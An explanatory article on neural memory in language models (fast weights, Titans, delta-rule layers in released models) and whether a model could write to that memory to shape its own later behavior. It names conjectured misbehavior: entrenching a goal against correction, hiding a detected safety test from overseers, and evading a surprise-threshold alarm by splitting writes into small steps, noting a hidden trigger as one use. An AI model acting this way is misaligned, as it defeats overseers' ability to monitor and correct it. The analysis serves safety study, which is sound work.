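# Can a model that writes its own memory parameters shape its own future behavior?

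## Neural networks whose memory weights change while they run

A neural memory is a part of a neural network, either a matrix or a small network, whose weights keep changing while the larger network is in use. Most neural networks have no such part, and their weights stay fixed after training unless someone trains them again. In a network with a neural memory, other parts of the network help determine each change to the memory, and the changed memory affects what the network does next. The question for AI safety is whether a model could use that influence to shape its own later behavior in ways that the people responsible for it did not choose and might not notice.

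### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers that represent the input, which for a language model is a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the results. The weights are adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that roughly hold what the network has learned. The activations are the intermediate results, which the network computes afresh for every input and which roughly hold what it has worked out so far about that input.

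Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong an output was. A language model's loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the training program computes the gradient, which is how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that weight grew a little, and then moves the weight a small distance the other way. For example, suppose a network has one weight, $w = 1$, and multiplies its input by $w$. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the squared error is $(2-6)^2 = 16$ and the gradient is $-16$. Subtracting 0.05 times the gradient raises $w$ to 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76. Training a large model means doing this to all the weights at once, over an enormous amount of text.

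After training, the developers freeze the weights, so anything the model picks up from a later conversation has to be stored in its activations. Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that a conventional recurrent network, which reads one token at a time, carries everything forward in a single vector (a list of numbers). A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a list that grows by two vectors per token. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) compare the effect of frozen weights to anterograde amnesia, because the model has its old knowledge and its immediate context but forms no new lasting memories.

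### A memory made of weights

Neural memory has properties of both activations and frozen weights. It changes with the text, as activations do, but it also multiplies the numbers that pass through it, as weights do, so changing the memory changes the function that the network computes. Researchers often call such weights "fast" and the frozen ones "slow". *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) defines test-time memory as fast weights, or a similar state, that belong to one sequence of text and change as the model reads it, while the slow weights stay fixed.

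The process resembles learning names at a party. A guest meets someone and connects their face, the key, with their name, the value. When the guest later glimpses the same person across a dim room, that glimpse is the query, and if it is close enough to the stored face, the guest recalls the name. The guest also has habits, such as which facial features to look at and whether to learn the name or only the profession. These habits act as the controller and don't change during the evening. Learning names that evening corresponds to the inner loop, and the years in which the guest became good or bad at names correspond to the outer loop.

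In a network, keys, values and queries are vectors. The controller computes them by multiplying the current input $x$ by three slow matrices, which gives $k = W_K x$, $v = W_V x$ and $q = W_Q x$. The simplest write rule adds one term to the memory matrix $M$ for each token, and reading is a multiplication:

$$M_{\text{new}} = M_{\text{old}} + v k^{\top}, \qquad \text{output} = M q$$

Suppose the memory starts at zero and the model stores the value (3, 5) under the key (1, 0). A later query with a similar key, (0.9, 0.1), retrieves (2.7, 4.5), which is 90% of the stored value. Storing a second value under the key (0, 1) would not change what the first key retrieves, because the two keys are orthogonal. If the second key resembled the first, the two values would partly blend. The controller chooses the key, so it determines which later situations will call up a memory and which older memories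 the new one will disturb.

In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* by Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), the inner loop updates only the memory and holds $W_K$ and $W_V$ fixed. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_Q$ and the rest of the network. It treats the memory's contents as temporary state rather than as a stored parameter. The outer loop has to differentiate through the memory's updates, which means taking gradients of gradients. Training therefore tunes the controller according to whether its writes helped the network predict text. After training, only the inner loop runs, as Chang notes in *Continual Learning and Memory (1)*. In the design of Sun and colleagues, the memory is reset to the same starting point for every new sequence.

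### From fast weights to Titans

Proposals for "fast" weights, which change quickly, date to the 1980s. Christoph von der Malsburg suggested multiplying fast and slow weights, and Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut suggested adding them. Irie and Gershman point out that neither proposal had a way to learn how the fast weights should change. Hinton and Plaut simply gave the two sets of weights different learning rates.

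Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) describes two networks, the first of which learns to produce weight changes for the second, depending on context. Part of the appeal was that one weight might hold a piece of information that would otherwise take up a whole unit. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) claims that before 1991 no network had learned by gradient descent to compute such changes quickly. Schmidhuber co-wrote that paper, but Irie and Gershman date the idea the same way. In these early systems, only ordinary gradient descent could alter the weights of the first network, called the controller. Schmidhuber soon proposed a network that could in principle rewrite all of its weights.

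The 2021 paper's title refers to an algebraic equivalence. A Transformer compares its query $q$ with every stored key, sharpens the scores with the softmax function, and uses them to mix the stored values. Without the softmax, the output is $V(K^{\top}q)$, where the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the stored keys and values. That equals $(VK^{\top})q$, and $VK^{\top}$ is the matrix that the additive write rule builds up, one token at a time. The same computation can therefore be described as using either a growing list of activations or a set of changing weights.

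The distinction between activations and weights is partly a matter of convention. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* that for any network that rewrites all its own weights, some network with fixed weights and a large enough memory gives the same outputs. This counts against treating neural memory as a wholly new kind of hazard. An ordinary model's early activations also shape its later ones. If neural memory deserves separate attention, the reasons must be practical, such as how much it holds, how long it lasts and how easily anyone can inspect it.

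Sun and colleagues revived the idea for modern language models with test-time training layers. Each layer's memory is a small model, either a linear map or a two-layer network, and each write is a gradient step that moves the memory's output for a key closer to the value paired with that key. Their models, which had up to 1.3 billion parameters, kept getting better at prediction as the context grew towards 32,000 tokens, whereas Mamba, a popular recurrent design, stopped improving after about 16,000.

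*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), from researchers at Google, followed on 31 December 2024. It uses a deeper memory, and its rule for writing to that memory depends on surprise, roughly the size of the memory's own error, with added momentum and forgetting. The researchers tested models of 170 to 760 million parameters, which are small by commercial standards, and report that the design scales to contexts of more than two million tokens.

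In newer work, the memory is harder to distinguish from the rest of the model. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) belongs to a family of methods that put the fast updates into a language model's existing layers instead of adding a separate module, so one part of an ordinary layer is memory and the rest is not. Neural memory has also spread beyond text. *NavTTT* (2026) uses it for navigation from a stream of camera images.

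### Three different worries

Nobody appears to have reported a model using neural memory in any of the following ways. These worries are conjectures, and evidence for one would not establish the others.

The most serious risk is entrenchment. Suppose a model has come to favor finishing its task whatever the side effects, and it writes to its memory in a way that makes this goal hard to dislodge. If a user later tells it to put caution first, the existing memory keeps pulling its behavior back toward the old goal. A goal is entrenched only if it resists correction, surviving both the next instruction and the next reset.

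A model can conceal information without any change in its goals. People who supervise language models rely a good deal on reading what the models write, including their written reasoning. During a long task, a model might detect that a file looks like part of a safety test and keep that information in its memory without putting it into words. An overseer who read all of the output would still miss it. Kirsch and Schmidhuber raise a milder version of this concern about systems that learn how to learn. They warn that the learning becomes harder to interpret and to monitor for biases that come from the data.

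A model might also steer its later dispositions, which is a much broader category and often harmless. It might write to memory to make itself terser, more trusting of one source, or quicker to refuse. Users want some of these changes. If someone asks for short answers, a memory that keeps the model brief for the rest of the session is working properly. Steering becomes a problem when the user or developer would have rejected the new disposition.

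Many assistants already keep notes between conversations, and a model could leave a misleading note for its later self. This is a separate problem from a model changing its own memory weights. Note-keeping systems store memory outside the model's parameters, as *Select-TTT* (2026) describes, and usually fetch entries by their similarity to the current question. A person can read and delete a suspicious note, but a neural memory has no separate entries to inspect because every write is spread through the same matrix. The two kinds of memory are becoming more alike, though. *NavTTT* cites a system called TMEM that moves an agent's experience out of its prompt and into parameters that change as it works.

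Tampering is the other related case. An attacker might plant text on a web page so that any model reading it stores a harmful association. This changes the model's memory and later behavior, but the purpose is the attacker's. Screening inputs is an obvious defense against tampering, but it does nothing against a model that makes unwelcome writes to its memory while reading innocent text.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a language model changes its own weights as an explicit task. This differs from neural memory, which the model writes to automatically whenever it reads.

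### Influence and purpose

Every model with a neural memory influences its own memory updates. Its controller computes the keys and values and, in many designs, the gates, which are numbers that scale how strongly to write and how much to forget. This influence is normal and not a concern in itself, much as a person's interests affect what they remember. The worries above apply to the narrower case of a model writing to memory in order to affect its later behavior, and not only to record the input.

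*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a way to draw this line without looking into anyone's mind. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that other action were also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she wouldn't water them if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were going to get it anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still have wanted the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

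The same test can be applied to memory. A model might read a contract and make a memory write that leaves it reluctant to discuss the penalty clause later. The test is whether the write would still be worth making if the reluctance were going to appear anyway. If so, perhaps because the write also stores dates that the model needs, the reluctance is a by-product; otherwise, it was the purpose of the write.

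This test would be awkward to run because the controller's weights are fixed while the model runs. Unless the model can adapt to the changed situation from context alone, an experimenter would have to retrain the controller in a setting that already supplies the reluctance, then check whether it stops making the write. Even then, the result could mislead. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioral test matches an agent's actual reasons if the agent is robustly optimal and adapts only when it gains by doing so. A trained network may fall well short of that, and the write might persist after retraining even if it no longer serves a purpose.

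Recording is also hard to distinguish from steering, except in extreme cases. The outer loop already favors writes that improve later predictions, so in a loose sense every trained write exists for its later effects. Storing a name in order to produce it on page 300 still counts as recording. But a write that amounts to "this user dislikes long answers" records a fact about the conversation and also disposes the model to be brief, and the same few numbers may do both.

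It also helps to distinguish behavior that would improve a system's performance from behavior the system has learned. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners whose outputs alter their later inputs. It calls an incentive present if the behavior would improve performance, revealed if the learner would come to perform the behavior given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does perform it. The paper does not treat such influence as bad in itself, since a collision alarm that prevents crashes, as intended, also changes its own future data. A more troubling example in the paper is a recommendation system that scores better by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

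In their simple tests, standard training mostly left such incentives hidden, and adding an outer loop could reveal them without changing the measure of performance. A model with neural memory already has an outer loop, but the parallel is loose. Their outer loop replaced the worst performers in a population of learners with copies of better ones, whereas the outer loop for a neural memory normally follows gradients. They chose the copying method partly because it gives the outer loop unusually direct control.

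## The surprise-driven write rule, step by step

Each write in Titans is a step of gradient descent on a loss used only for the memory. Behrouz and colleagues add momentum, which carries part of each write over to the next token, and forgetting, which shrinks what the memory already holds.

### From the input to surprise

For token number $t$, the controller computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ from the input $x_t$. The memory takes the key and produces its own guess at the value, written $M_{t-1}(k_t)$. The loss is the squared distance between the guess and the value:

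$$\ell(M_{t-1}; x_t) = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

Surprise is the gradient of this loss, and the simplest version of the rule subtracts it from the memory after scaling it by the write strength $\theta_t$:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

Suppose a novel introduces Anna as a doctor. At first the memory returns nothing useful for the key that stands for Anna, so the gradient is large and the write is too. By the tenth mention the memory already returns something close to "doctor", and the network writes very little. If chapter nine reveals that Anna is a spy, the controller pairs the old key with a new value and surprise jumps again. (Real keys and values are learned vectors and rarely correspond so neatly to English words.)

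Behrouz and colleagues describe surprise as a gradient "with respect to the input", but their formula differentiates with respect to the memory's weights. The update subtracts the gradient from the memory, so the two must have the same shape. For a matrix memory, the gradient is $2(Mk - v)k^{\top}$, the memory's error multiplied by the key. This is zero whenever the memory already returns the right value, however strange the text is. The controller supplies both the key and the value, so surprise measures the gap between the memory's output and the controller's value. A startling sentence therefore causes little surprise if the controller maps it to a familiar key and value.

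Suppose the memory is a single number, $m$, that starts at 0, the key and the value are both 1, and $\theta = 0.25$. The loss is $(m-1)^2$ and its gradient is $2(m-1)$, which is $-2$ at the start, so the first write adds 0.5. If the same pair comes up again, the gradient is $-1$, and the second write brings $m$ to 0.75. Each repetition halves the remaining error, so $m$ approaches 1 without passing it.

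### Momentum and forgetting

The full rule keeps a second quantity, $S$, which has the same shape as the memory and holds a running total of recent surprise:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell_t$$

$$M_t = (1 - \alpha_t) M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $\nabla \ell_t$ is short for the surprise at token $t$, $\eta_t$ sets how much of the previous write carries over, and $\alpha_t$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory disappears. The controller computes all three gates from the current input. With $\eta = 0.5$ and no forgetting, the one-number example runs as follows:

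| Write | $m$ without momentum | Gradient, with momentum | $S$ | $m$ with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.96875 | 0.5 | −0.125 | 1.125 |

After the second write the memory is exactly right and surprise is zero, but the third write still adds 0.25. The error is then in the other direction and starts to pull $m$ back.

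That correction depends on the same key coming up again. In a matrix memory, tokens with orthogonal keys would not correct the overshoot, so the final stored value would depend on when the text moved on to such tokens. If it moved on after the first write, leftover momentum would add 0.25, then 0.125 and so on, bringing the stored value from 0.5 towards the correct value of 1. If it moved on after the second write, the same additions would take the stored value from 1 towards 1.5.

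Behrouz and colleagues justify momentum by analogy with human memory. A startling event holds people's attention for a while, so they remember the whole episode and not only its first instant. In the equations, however, momentum only repeats earlier writes, because $S$ contains old errors multiplied by old keys. It doesn't strengthen the write for a new token, which depends on that token's own gradient and on $\theta_t$.

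Forgetting scales down the whole memory. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no momentum, the example settles at about 0.83 instead of 1, where each write just replaces what decays. Letting $\alpha_t$ approach 1 removes the old contents, but the rule still adds $S_t$ afterwards, so Behrouz and colleagues' statement that this clears the entire memory is true only of the old contents. If $\alpha$ were 1 at the third write in the table, $m$ would drop to 0.25, not 0. Forgetting also shrinks the trained starting weights along with everything written since, whereas a reset restores those weights.

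In practice, recomputing surprise after every token would make training slow, so the network splits the text into chunks and measures every surprise in a chunk against the memory as it stood when the chunk began. If the pair from the example came up four times in one chunk, each gradient would be $-2$, and $m$ would reach 2 even without momentum. The outer loop can learn smaller writes to compensate, but surprise still doesn't fall when a pair repeats within a chunk.

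### Where the memory sits in the network

Behrouz and colleagues tried three ways of combining the memory with attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer compares tokens directly. In the variant called "memory as context", the network splits the text into segments and uses each one to query the memory. It puts what it retrieves in front of the segment, along with learned vectors that stay fixed during use, and runs attention over all of this. It then writes the output of attention, rather than the raw segment, to the memory.

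This arrangement creates a loop. What the memory returns for a segment influences the attention output, and the controller computes the next keys and values from that output. The memory's old contents therefore affect what the network stores next, even when the new text is unrelated to them. Behrouz and colleagues see an advantage in this arrangement because attention can filter out tokens that aren't worth storing, which saves space in the memory.

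In "memory as a gate", the memory and short-range attention process the same input in parallel, and the network multiplies their outputs. In "memory as a layer", attention processes the memory's output. Neither variant passes the input through attention before writing to memory, so the loop is less direct. The loop still exists in a network with many layers, because the input to a higher layer depends on the memories in lower layers.

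### What the Titans experiments measured

Behrouz and colleagues trained their models on 15 billion tokens of web text, or 30 billion for the largest size, in sequences of 4,000 tokens. The outer loop could therefore adjust the controller only for effects that appeared within 4,000 tokens. Good results on much longer sequences show that what the controller learned carries over to those lengths, but training did not directly select for performance there.

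At 760 million parameters, the memory without attention had a perplexity of 20.04 on Wikipedia text, against 25.21 for a comparable Transformer. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better.) The lead over more similar models was smaller. On a set of common-sense tests, memory as context averaged 52.5%, against 51.4% for a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet, a simpler memory design.

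The gap was far wider on retrieval. In "needle in a haystack" tests, researchers hide a piece of information in a long, irrelevant text and ask the model to produce it. On the hardest of three versions, at 16,000 tokens, the memory alone scored 80.6% and the memory-as-context design scored 95.2%. DeltaNet, Mamba2 and the earlier test-time training layers scored zero.

Behrouz and colleagues also changed one component at a time, starting from the memory module without attention:

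| Version | Perplexity (lower is better) | Reasoning accuracy | Long-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory module | 27.01 | 47.83% | 92.68% |
| Single matrix instead of a deep memory | 28.49 | 46.97% | 85.34% |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 45.49% | 87.12% |
| No forgetting | 29.04 | 45.11% | 85.60% |
| No convolution (a step that mixes neighboring tokens) | 28.73 | 45.82% | 90.28% |
| No fixed learned vectors | 27.63 | 46.35% | 92.49% |

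Forgetting contributed most to ordinary prediction. For long contexts, the depth of the memory mattered about as much. None of these versions just turned off writing during use, so the table cannot separate the benefit of a changing memory from that of an extra trained module.

### An attempt to rebuild it

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, had to reconstruct the design without official code. The original description did not specify, for example, whether the model predicts from every chunk or only the last, or whether the memory-as-context block can be stacked. They built a small, configurable version and tried several plausible answers to each.

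They reproduced the central claim that the memory helps. In a movie recommendation task, adding it to an attention-only version raised the mean reciprocal rank, a score that is higher when the right film is nearer the top of the list, from 0.34 to 0.44. BERT4Rec, an established recommendation model, still did slightly better at 0.45. In a task of filling in missing words, removing the memory lowered accuracy from 5.5% to 5.2%. Both accuracies are so low that we can infer little from them about a capable language model.

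They could not match the original forecasting results. Their memory module had a mean squared error of 0.487 on a standard dataset of electrical transformer temperatures, compared with the 0.420 Behrouz and colleagues reported. The setup may explain part of the gap, because a rival model, iTransformer, also did worse in the rebuild (0.493) than in the original table (0.454). Hardware limited their inputs to 128–512 tokens, so they did not test the claims about very long contexts.

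In their most relevant experiment, Di Nepi and colleagues froze everything except the memory, which they kept updating on news articles through its associative loss. They then measured whether the model got better at filling in missing words. After 50 passes through the data, the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that they slowly fell. The researchers conclude that memory updates alone were not enough for meaningful learning at test time, and suggest that the frozen keys and values may no longer have suited the changing memory.

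The loss helps explain this result. It rewards the memory for returning the controller's values and has no term for the missing words, so better recall improves predictions only if the rest of the network has already learned to use the retrieved values. The experiment is evidence against the idea that this kind of memory will learn new skills simply by running for a long time. It is much weaker evidence about whether a trained controller can use the memory to carry a fact or a tendency from one page to the next.

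### The delta rule as a special case

If the memory is a single matrix and there is no momentum, the Titans rule shrinks to one line. Writing $\beta_t$ for $2\theta_t$ gives

$$M_t = (1 - \alpha_t) M_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - M_{t-1} k_t) k_t^{\top}$$

Without forgetting, this is the delta rule, which Behrouz and colleagues trace to Widrow and Hoff in 1988. The network looks up what the memory holds under the key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes the difference. Suppose the memory holds (3, 5) under the key (1, 0). Storing the same pair again would double the value to (6, 10) under the additive rule, but the delta rule changes nothing because the difference is zero. If the new value is (4, 4), the write replaces the old value completely when $\beta = 1$ and moves it halfway, to (3.5, 4.5), when $\beta = 0.5$.

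The additive rule is also a kind of gradient descent, in which every gradient is measured at a fixed starting memory of zero, so the error is always the whole value. A delta-rule memory that updates in chunks would therefore behave additively within each chunk and correct itself only at the boundaries, though software can also compute the exact delta rule in parallel.

The delta rule can correct one association while leaving orthogonal ones alone, but it cannot clear out old material that no new key touches. A forgetting gate can clear that material, but it fades everything it scales. Gated DeltaNet combines the two, though its details, such as whether decay comes before or after the lookup, can differ slightly from the line above.

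Kimi Delta Attention, a newer variant, makes the forgetting more selective. Gated DeltaNet applies one decay coefficient to each attention head (one of several parallel memories in a layer), while Kimi Delta Attention applies a separate coefficient to each row of the matrix (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). It can therefore keep some stored features much longer than others in the same memory. In the AliceAI team's own tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching to Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

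### Using the next token as the target

Every rule so far trains the memory to match values that the controller invents. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, drop the keys and values from the inner loop and use the language model's ordinary loss there. The model predicts the next token, reads the real one, and takes a gradient step on its mistake:

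$$\ell_t(M) = -\log p_M(x_t \mid \text{earlier text})$$

A hypothetical Transformer with no attention illustrates how this stores information. It can use only the current token as input. It reads the first token and predicts the second. The gradient step then leaves a trace of both tokens in the weights, and that trace can help the model predict the third.

Older methods updated the weights of models that had not been trained for such updates. In a small experiment with an attention-free model, this predicted barely better than leaving the weights unchanged. Tandon and colleagues instead trained the starting weights so that the loss would be low after the updates, and the attention-free model then predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

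Their main design keeps attention over the most recent 8,000 tokens. Feed-forward layers are the parts of a Transformer that process each position separately. During use, the model updates existing feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network, taking one step per 1,000 tokens. Each updated block also has a second feed-forward layer that stays frozen to preserve what the model learned in training. In the 760-million-parameter model, 88 million parameters change as the model reads.

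The choice of inner loss affected performance. In 760-million-parameter models reading 8,000 tokens, adding a key-value memory lowered the loss from 2.827 to 2.818, and the full next-token design lowered it to 2.805. At 3 billion parameters, the next-token version kept pace with full attention up to 128,000 tokens, while a Gated DeltaNet hybrid fell behind as the context grew.

It was much worse than full attention at recalling details. The model found a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Gated DeltaNet scored 7% and a key-value memory similar to Titans scored 1%. The Titans experiments, by contrast, showed near-perfect retrieval. At 16,000 tokens, an earlier test-time training layer scored 88% on the passkey test run by Behrouz and colleagues, while a related key-value memory scored 43% on the one run by Tandon and colleagues. The architectures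 and training differed, so we can't tell from either set of results how much detail the write rule itself can preserve. A model could still retain the gist of a long text, or a change in tone, without being able to repeat a password from it.

In next-token training, the controller cannot choose the targets while the model reads a document, because each target is the document's actual next token. But the model could still steer itself through what it writes. Once it has generated enough tokens to fill a batch, it takes a gradient step on them and continues with the changed weights. An overseer can at least read these targets, but not a value vector. Tandon and colleagues propose going further by having models train on filtered or rephrased versions of what they have read.

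### Which released models have such memories

Memories that follow the gated delta rule are now common in large open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, alternated Gated DeltaNet layers with full attention, according to vLLM (2025), which makes software for running language models. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* describes roughly three such layers for every full-attention layer in the 397-billion-parameter model that followed. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that the Qwen team kept the hybrid through Qwen3.8 and that a preview of the Qwen4 architecture still uses Gated DeltaNet. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) says the model combines linear and sparse attention, which fits the preview, but does not name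 the write rule.

The Chinese company Moonshot took a similar path with its Kimi models. It first tried Kimi Delta Attention in a 48-billion-parameter hybrid model, which *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, 2025) reports outperformed full attention in fair comparisons. Moonshot then built the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on the same mechanism (Kimi, 2026). Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* counts 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers among K3's 93, and the same number in K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026. GLM-5.3-Flash also uses Kimi Delta Attention.

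The part of these models that changes as they run contains many numbers but is small relative to the whole model. Qwen's model card for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 lists 92 layers, of which 69 use Gated DeltaNet, each with 128 value heads of dimension 128. If every value head keeps its own 128-by-128 matrix, as is usual in this design, about 145 million numbers change while the model runs, equal to around 0.006% of its parameter count.

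These layers are simpler than the memory in Titans. Each head's memory is a matrix, not a deep network, and the rule has no momentum, so a write is not repeated after the error is gone. The models also keep some attention layers that can look up earlier tokens directly, so the neural memory is only one of two routes by which early text affects later output. The memory state can still be saved and reused across requests, which lets several conversations start from the same earlier writes. Conventional prefix caching, which saves a server from processing the same opening text twice, did not readily suit Kimi Delta Attention, so Moonshot wrote new caching software for Kimi K3.

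## What the gates, keys and values let a model control

For every token, the controller in Titans produces three gates, a key and a value. Each affects the memory differently, so each is a possible means of steering. The equations show how much a single write could change the memory, but not whether a running model can set these quantities on purpose. The closest evidence on that comes from experiments in which researchers asked language models to control their own activations.

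### The gates at their extremes

Suppose an assistant reading a long email thread reaches a message that changes the budget. If the write strength θ is 0 at that point, the message's surprise adds nothing to the memory. The memory may still change, because momentum can add part of an earlier write and forgetting can shrink everything stored, so blocking a write completely takes more than one gate.

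Behrouz and colleagues intend η to fall towards 0 when the subject changes, so that old surprise doesn't carry over into new material, and to rise towards 1 when a token is closely related to the ones just before it. If η stays constant and nothing fades, a single write eventually adds 1/(1 − η) times its original size, which is twice the size at η = 0.5 and ten times at η = 0.9. At η = 1, the same update is added to the memory again at every token until η drops. The gates at later tokens can therefore matter more than those at the token that caused the write. A controller could write a tenth of the change it needs and let momentum add the rest during unrelated text.

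The forgetting gate α scales the whole memory, so it can't delete a single item. The controller can do that by writing a value of zero to the item's key at the right strength. The memory then returns nothing for that key and keeps whatever it holds under orthogonal keys. The assistant could delete the old budget this way and still keep the client's name.

Behrouz and colleagues computed the gates separately for each token in their experiments. They also suggest a faster version that uses one set of gates for a whole chunk of text. This would make control much coarser, since the controller could no longer block one token and store the one next to it.

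### How much one write can change

Take a memory that is a single matrix, and set α and η to 0. The key has length 1, as it does in Titans, where the network rescales every key and query to that length. Each write then follows the delta rule, with 2θ in place of β:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} - 2\theta\,(M_{t-1}k - v)\,k^{\top}$$

To see what the memory now returns for the same key, multiply both sides by $k$. Since $k^{\top}k = 1$,

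$$M_t k = (1 - 2\theta)\,M_{t-1}k + 2\theta\, v$$

At θ = 0.5 the first term disappears and the memory returns exactly $v$, regardless of what it returned before or how many earlier writes built up that value. If fifty messages have stored a user's preference for caution under one key, a single write under that key can replace it. At θ = 1 the write overshoots $v$ and leaves an error as large as the original one, in the opposite direction.

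(The figure of 0.5 depends on the factor of 2 that comes from differentiating a square. When Behrouz and colleagues derive their parallel training method they leave that factor out, and on that convention an exact write needs θ = 1.)

When θ = 0.5 and α is above 0, forgetting makes the memory return $v - \alpha M_{t-1}k$ instead of $v$, because the network measures surprise against the memory as it was before any forgetting. For example, if the memory holds (3, 5) under a key, the new value is (4, 4) and α is 1, the memory ends up returning (1, −1), the new value minus the old one. The table lists this case with some simpler ones.

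| θ | η | α | Effect on a matrix memory with a unit-length key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing changes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | The previous update goes in again, whatever the current token is |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Everything disappears, including the trained starting weights |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | The key now returns exactly the new value |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Everything disappears except the difference between the new value and the old one |

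This algebra applies most directly to the matrix memories in released models such as Qwen and Kimi. Titans also uses deeper memories. In these, one gradient step usually moves the output towards the value, but no single setting of θ guarantees an exact write.

### Surprise depends on the controller's own target

A rule that writes more when something is surprising doesn't reliably prevent a model from making large changes to its memory while it reads dull text, because surprise depends on the value the controller chooses. For a matrix memory and a unit-length key, the size of the surprise is twice the distance between that value and what the memory returns. An entirely predictable sentence, such as "The meeting is at three", could still cause a large write if the controller pairs it with a value far from the memory's current output.

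An alarm on surprise would, in theory, be easy to avoid. Suppose engineers flag any surprise above 1, and the memory is a single number that returns 0 for some key. Moving it to 1 in one exact write produces a surprise of 2 and sets off the alarm. Ten exact writes with targets of 0.1, 0.2 and so on would reach the same value with a surprise of only 0.2 each. The controller would need to know roughly what the memory already returns, and in the memory-as-context design, it can learn this from retrieved memories.

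None of this has been observed. A controller that learned to encode ordinary text faithfully will produce surprise that tracks the text fairly well, so an engineer could reasonably use surprise to find where a document changes topic. But low surprise isn't evidence that the controller is encoding the text faithfully, because an unfaithful controller can produce it too.

### When the text supplies the target

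The next-token loss in the design by Tandon and colleagues removes this freedom while the model reads, but the model still has some influence over which later inputs each update affects. The gradient for a weight matrix inside a network is an error signal multiplied by the matrix's input, so the activations from earlier layers act as a key.

When the model generates text by sampling from its own probabilities, it supplies its own targets, but on average they don't push its weights in any particular direction on the first step. Suppose the next word will be either "brief" or "long", with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and one adjustable number sets the balance. Training on "brief" raises that number by 0.2 (times the step size), and training on "long" lowers it by 0.8, so the average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The same cancellation holds for longer passages, as long as the weights don't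 change while the model writes them. A particular passage will still move the weights.

The cancellation fails if the system doesn't sample from the unaltered probabilities. If it always picks the likeliest word, every update favors "brief", strengthening the model's existing tendency. Whoever runs the model usually chooses the sampling method.

### One representation sets every lever

The model can't set the key, the value and the three gates independently, because all five come from the same representation of the text, $x$, through weights that stay fixed. If $x$ contains $d$ numbers, they determine $d$ entries of the key, $d$ entries of the value and three gates.

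This restriction is severe in the simplest case. In Behrouz and colleagues' formula, $W_K$ is a square matrix. If it is invertible, the key's direction determines the direction of $x$, and only the length of $x$ can still change the value. For example, a trained controller might encode any sentence about safety checks with one key and a value that favors doing the checks. The running model then couldn't attach the opposite value to that key unless some representation happened to produce both.

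Real designs are looser. Titans mixes neighboring tokens into each key and value, then passes both through SiLU, a nonlinear function whose output never goes below about −0.28, so the stored values can't have large negative entries. Many models also split the memory into heads that are much smaller than $x$, so many different representations share the same key in any one head. Even so, the controller's training determines which combinations of key, value and gates are available, and the running model can only select from them. A training process that favored steering would therefore have far more options than a finished model trying to steer without such training.

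### Interference and capacity

A write to a matrix memory changes what it returns in one key direction. For any later query $q$, the output changes by

$$2\theta\,(v - M_{t-1}k)\,(k \cdot q)$$

so the effect is proportional to the overlap between the query and the key.

Most keys overlap at least a little, so a write under one key can change what another returns. Suppose an empty memory first stores (3, 5) under the key (1, 0), and then makes an exact write of (0, 10) under the key (0.6, 0.8), which has an overlap of 0.6 with the first. The second key now returns (0, 10), but the first returns (1.92, 9.2) instead of (3, 5). A model could in principle use this to alter a memory without ever using that memory's own key. The same overlap would also make it hard for the model to keep its own writes intact.

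This creates a trade-off for any attempt at steering. A disposition that should appear in many situations needs a key that overlaps with many queries, but if later keys resemble those queries, ordinary reading will keep disturbing it. A write under an unusual key is safer from later text, but it affects behavior only when a later query resembles that key. Such a write suits a hidden trigger better than a general change of goals.

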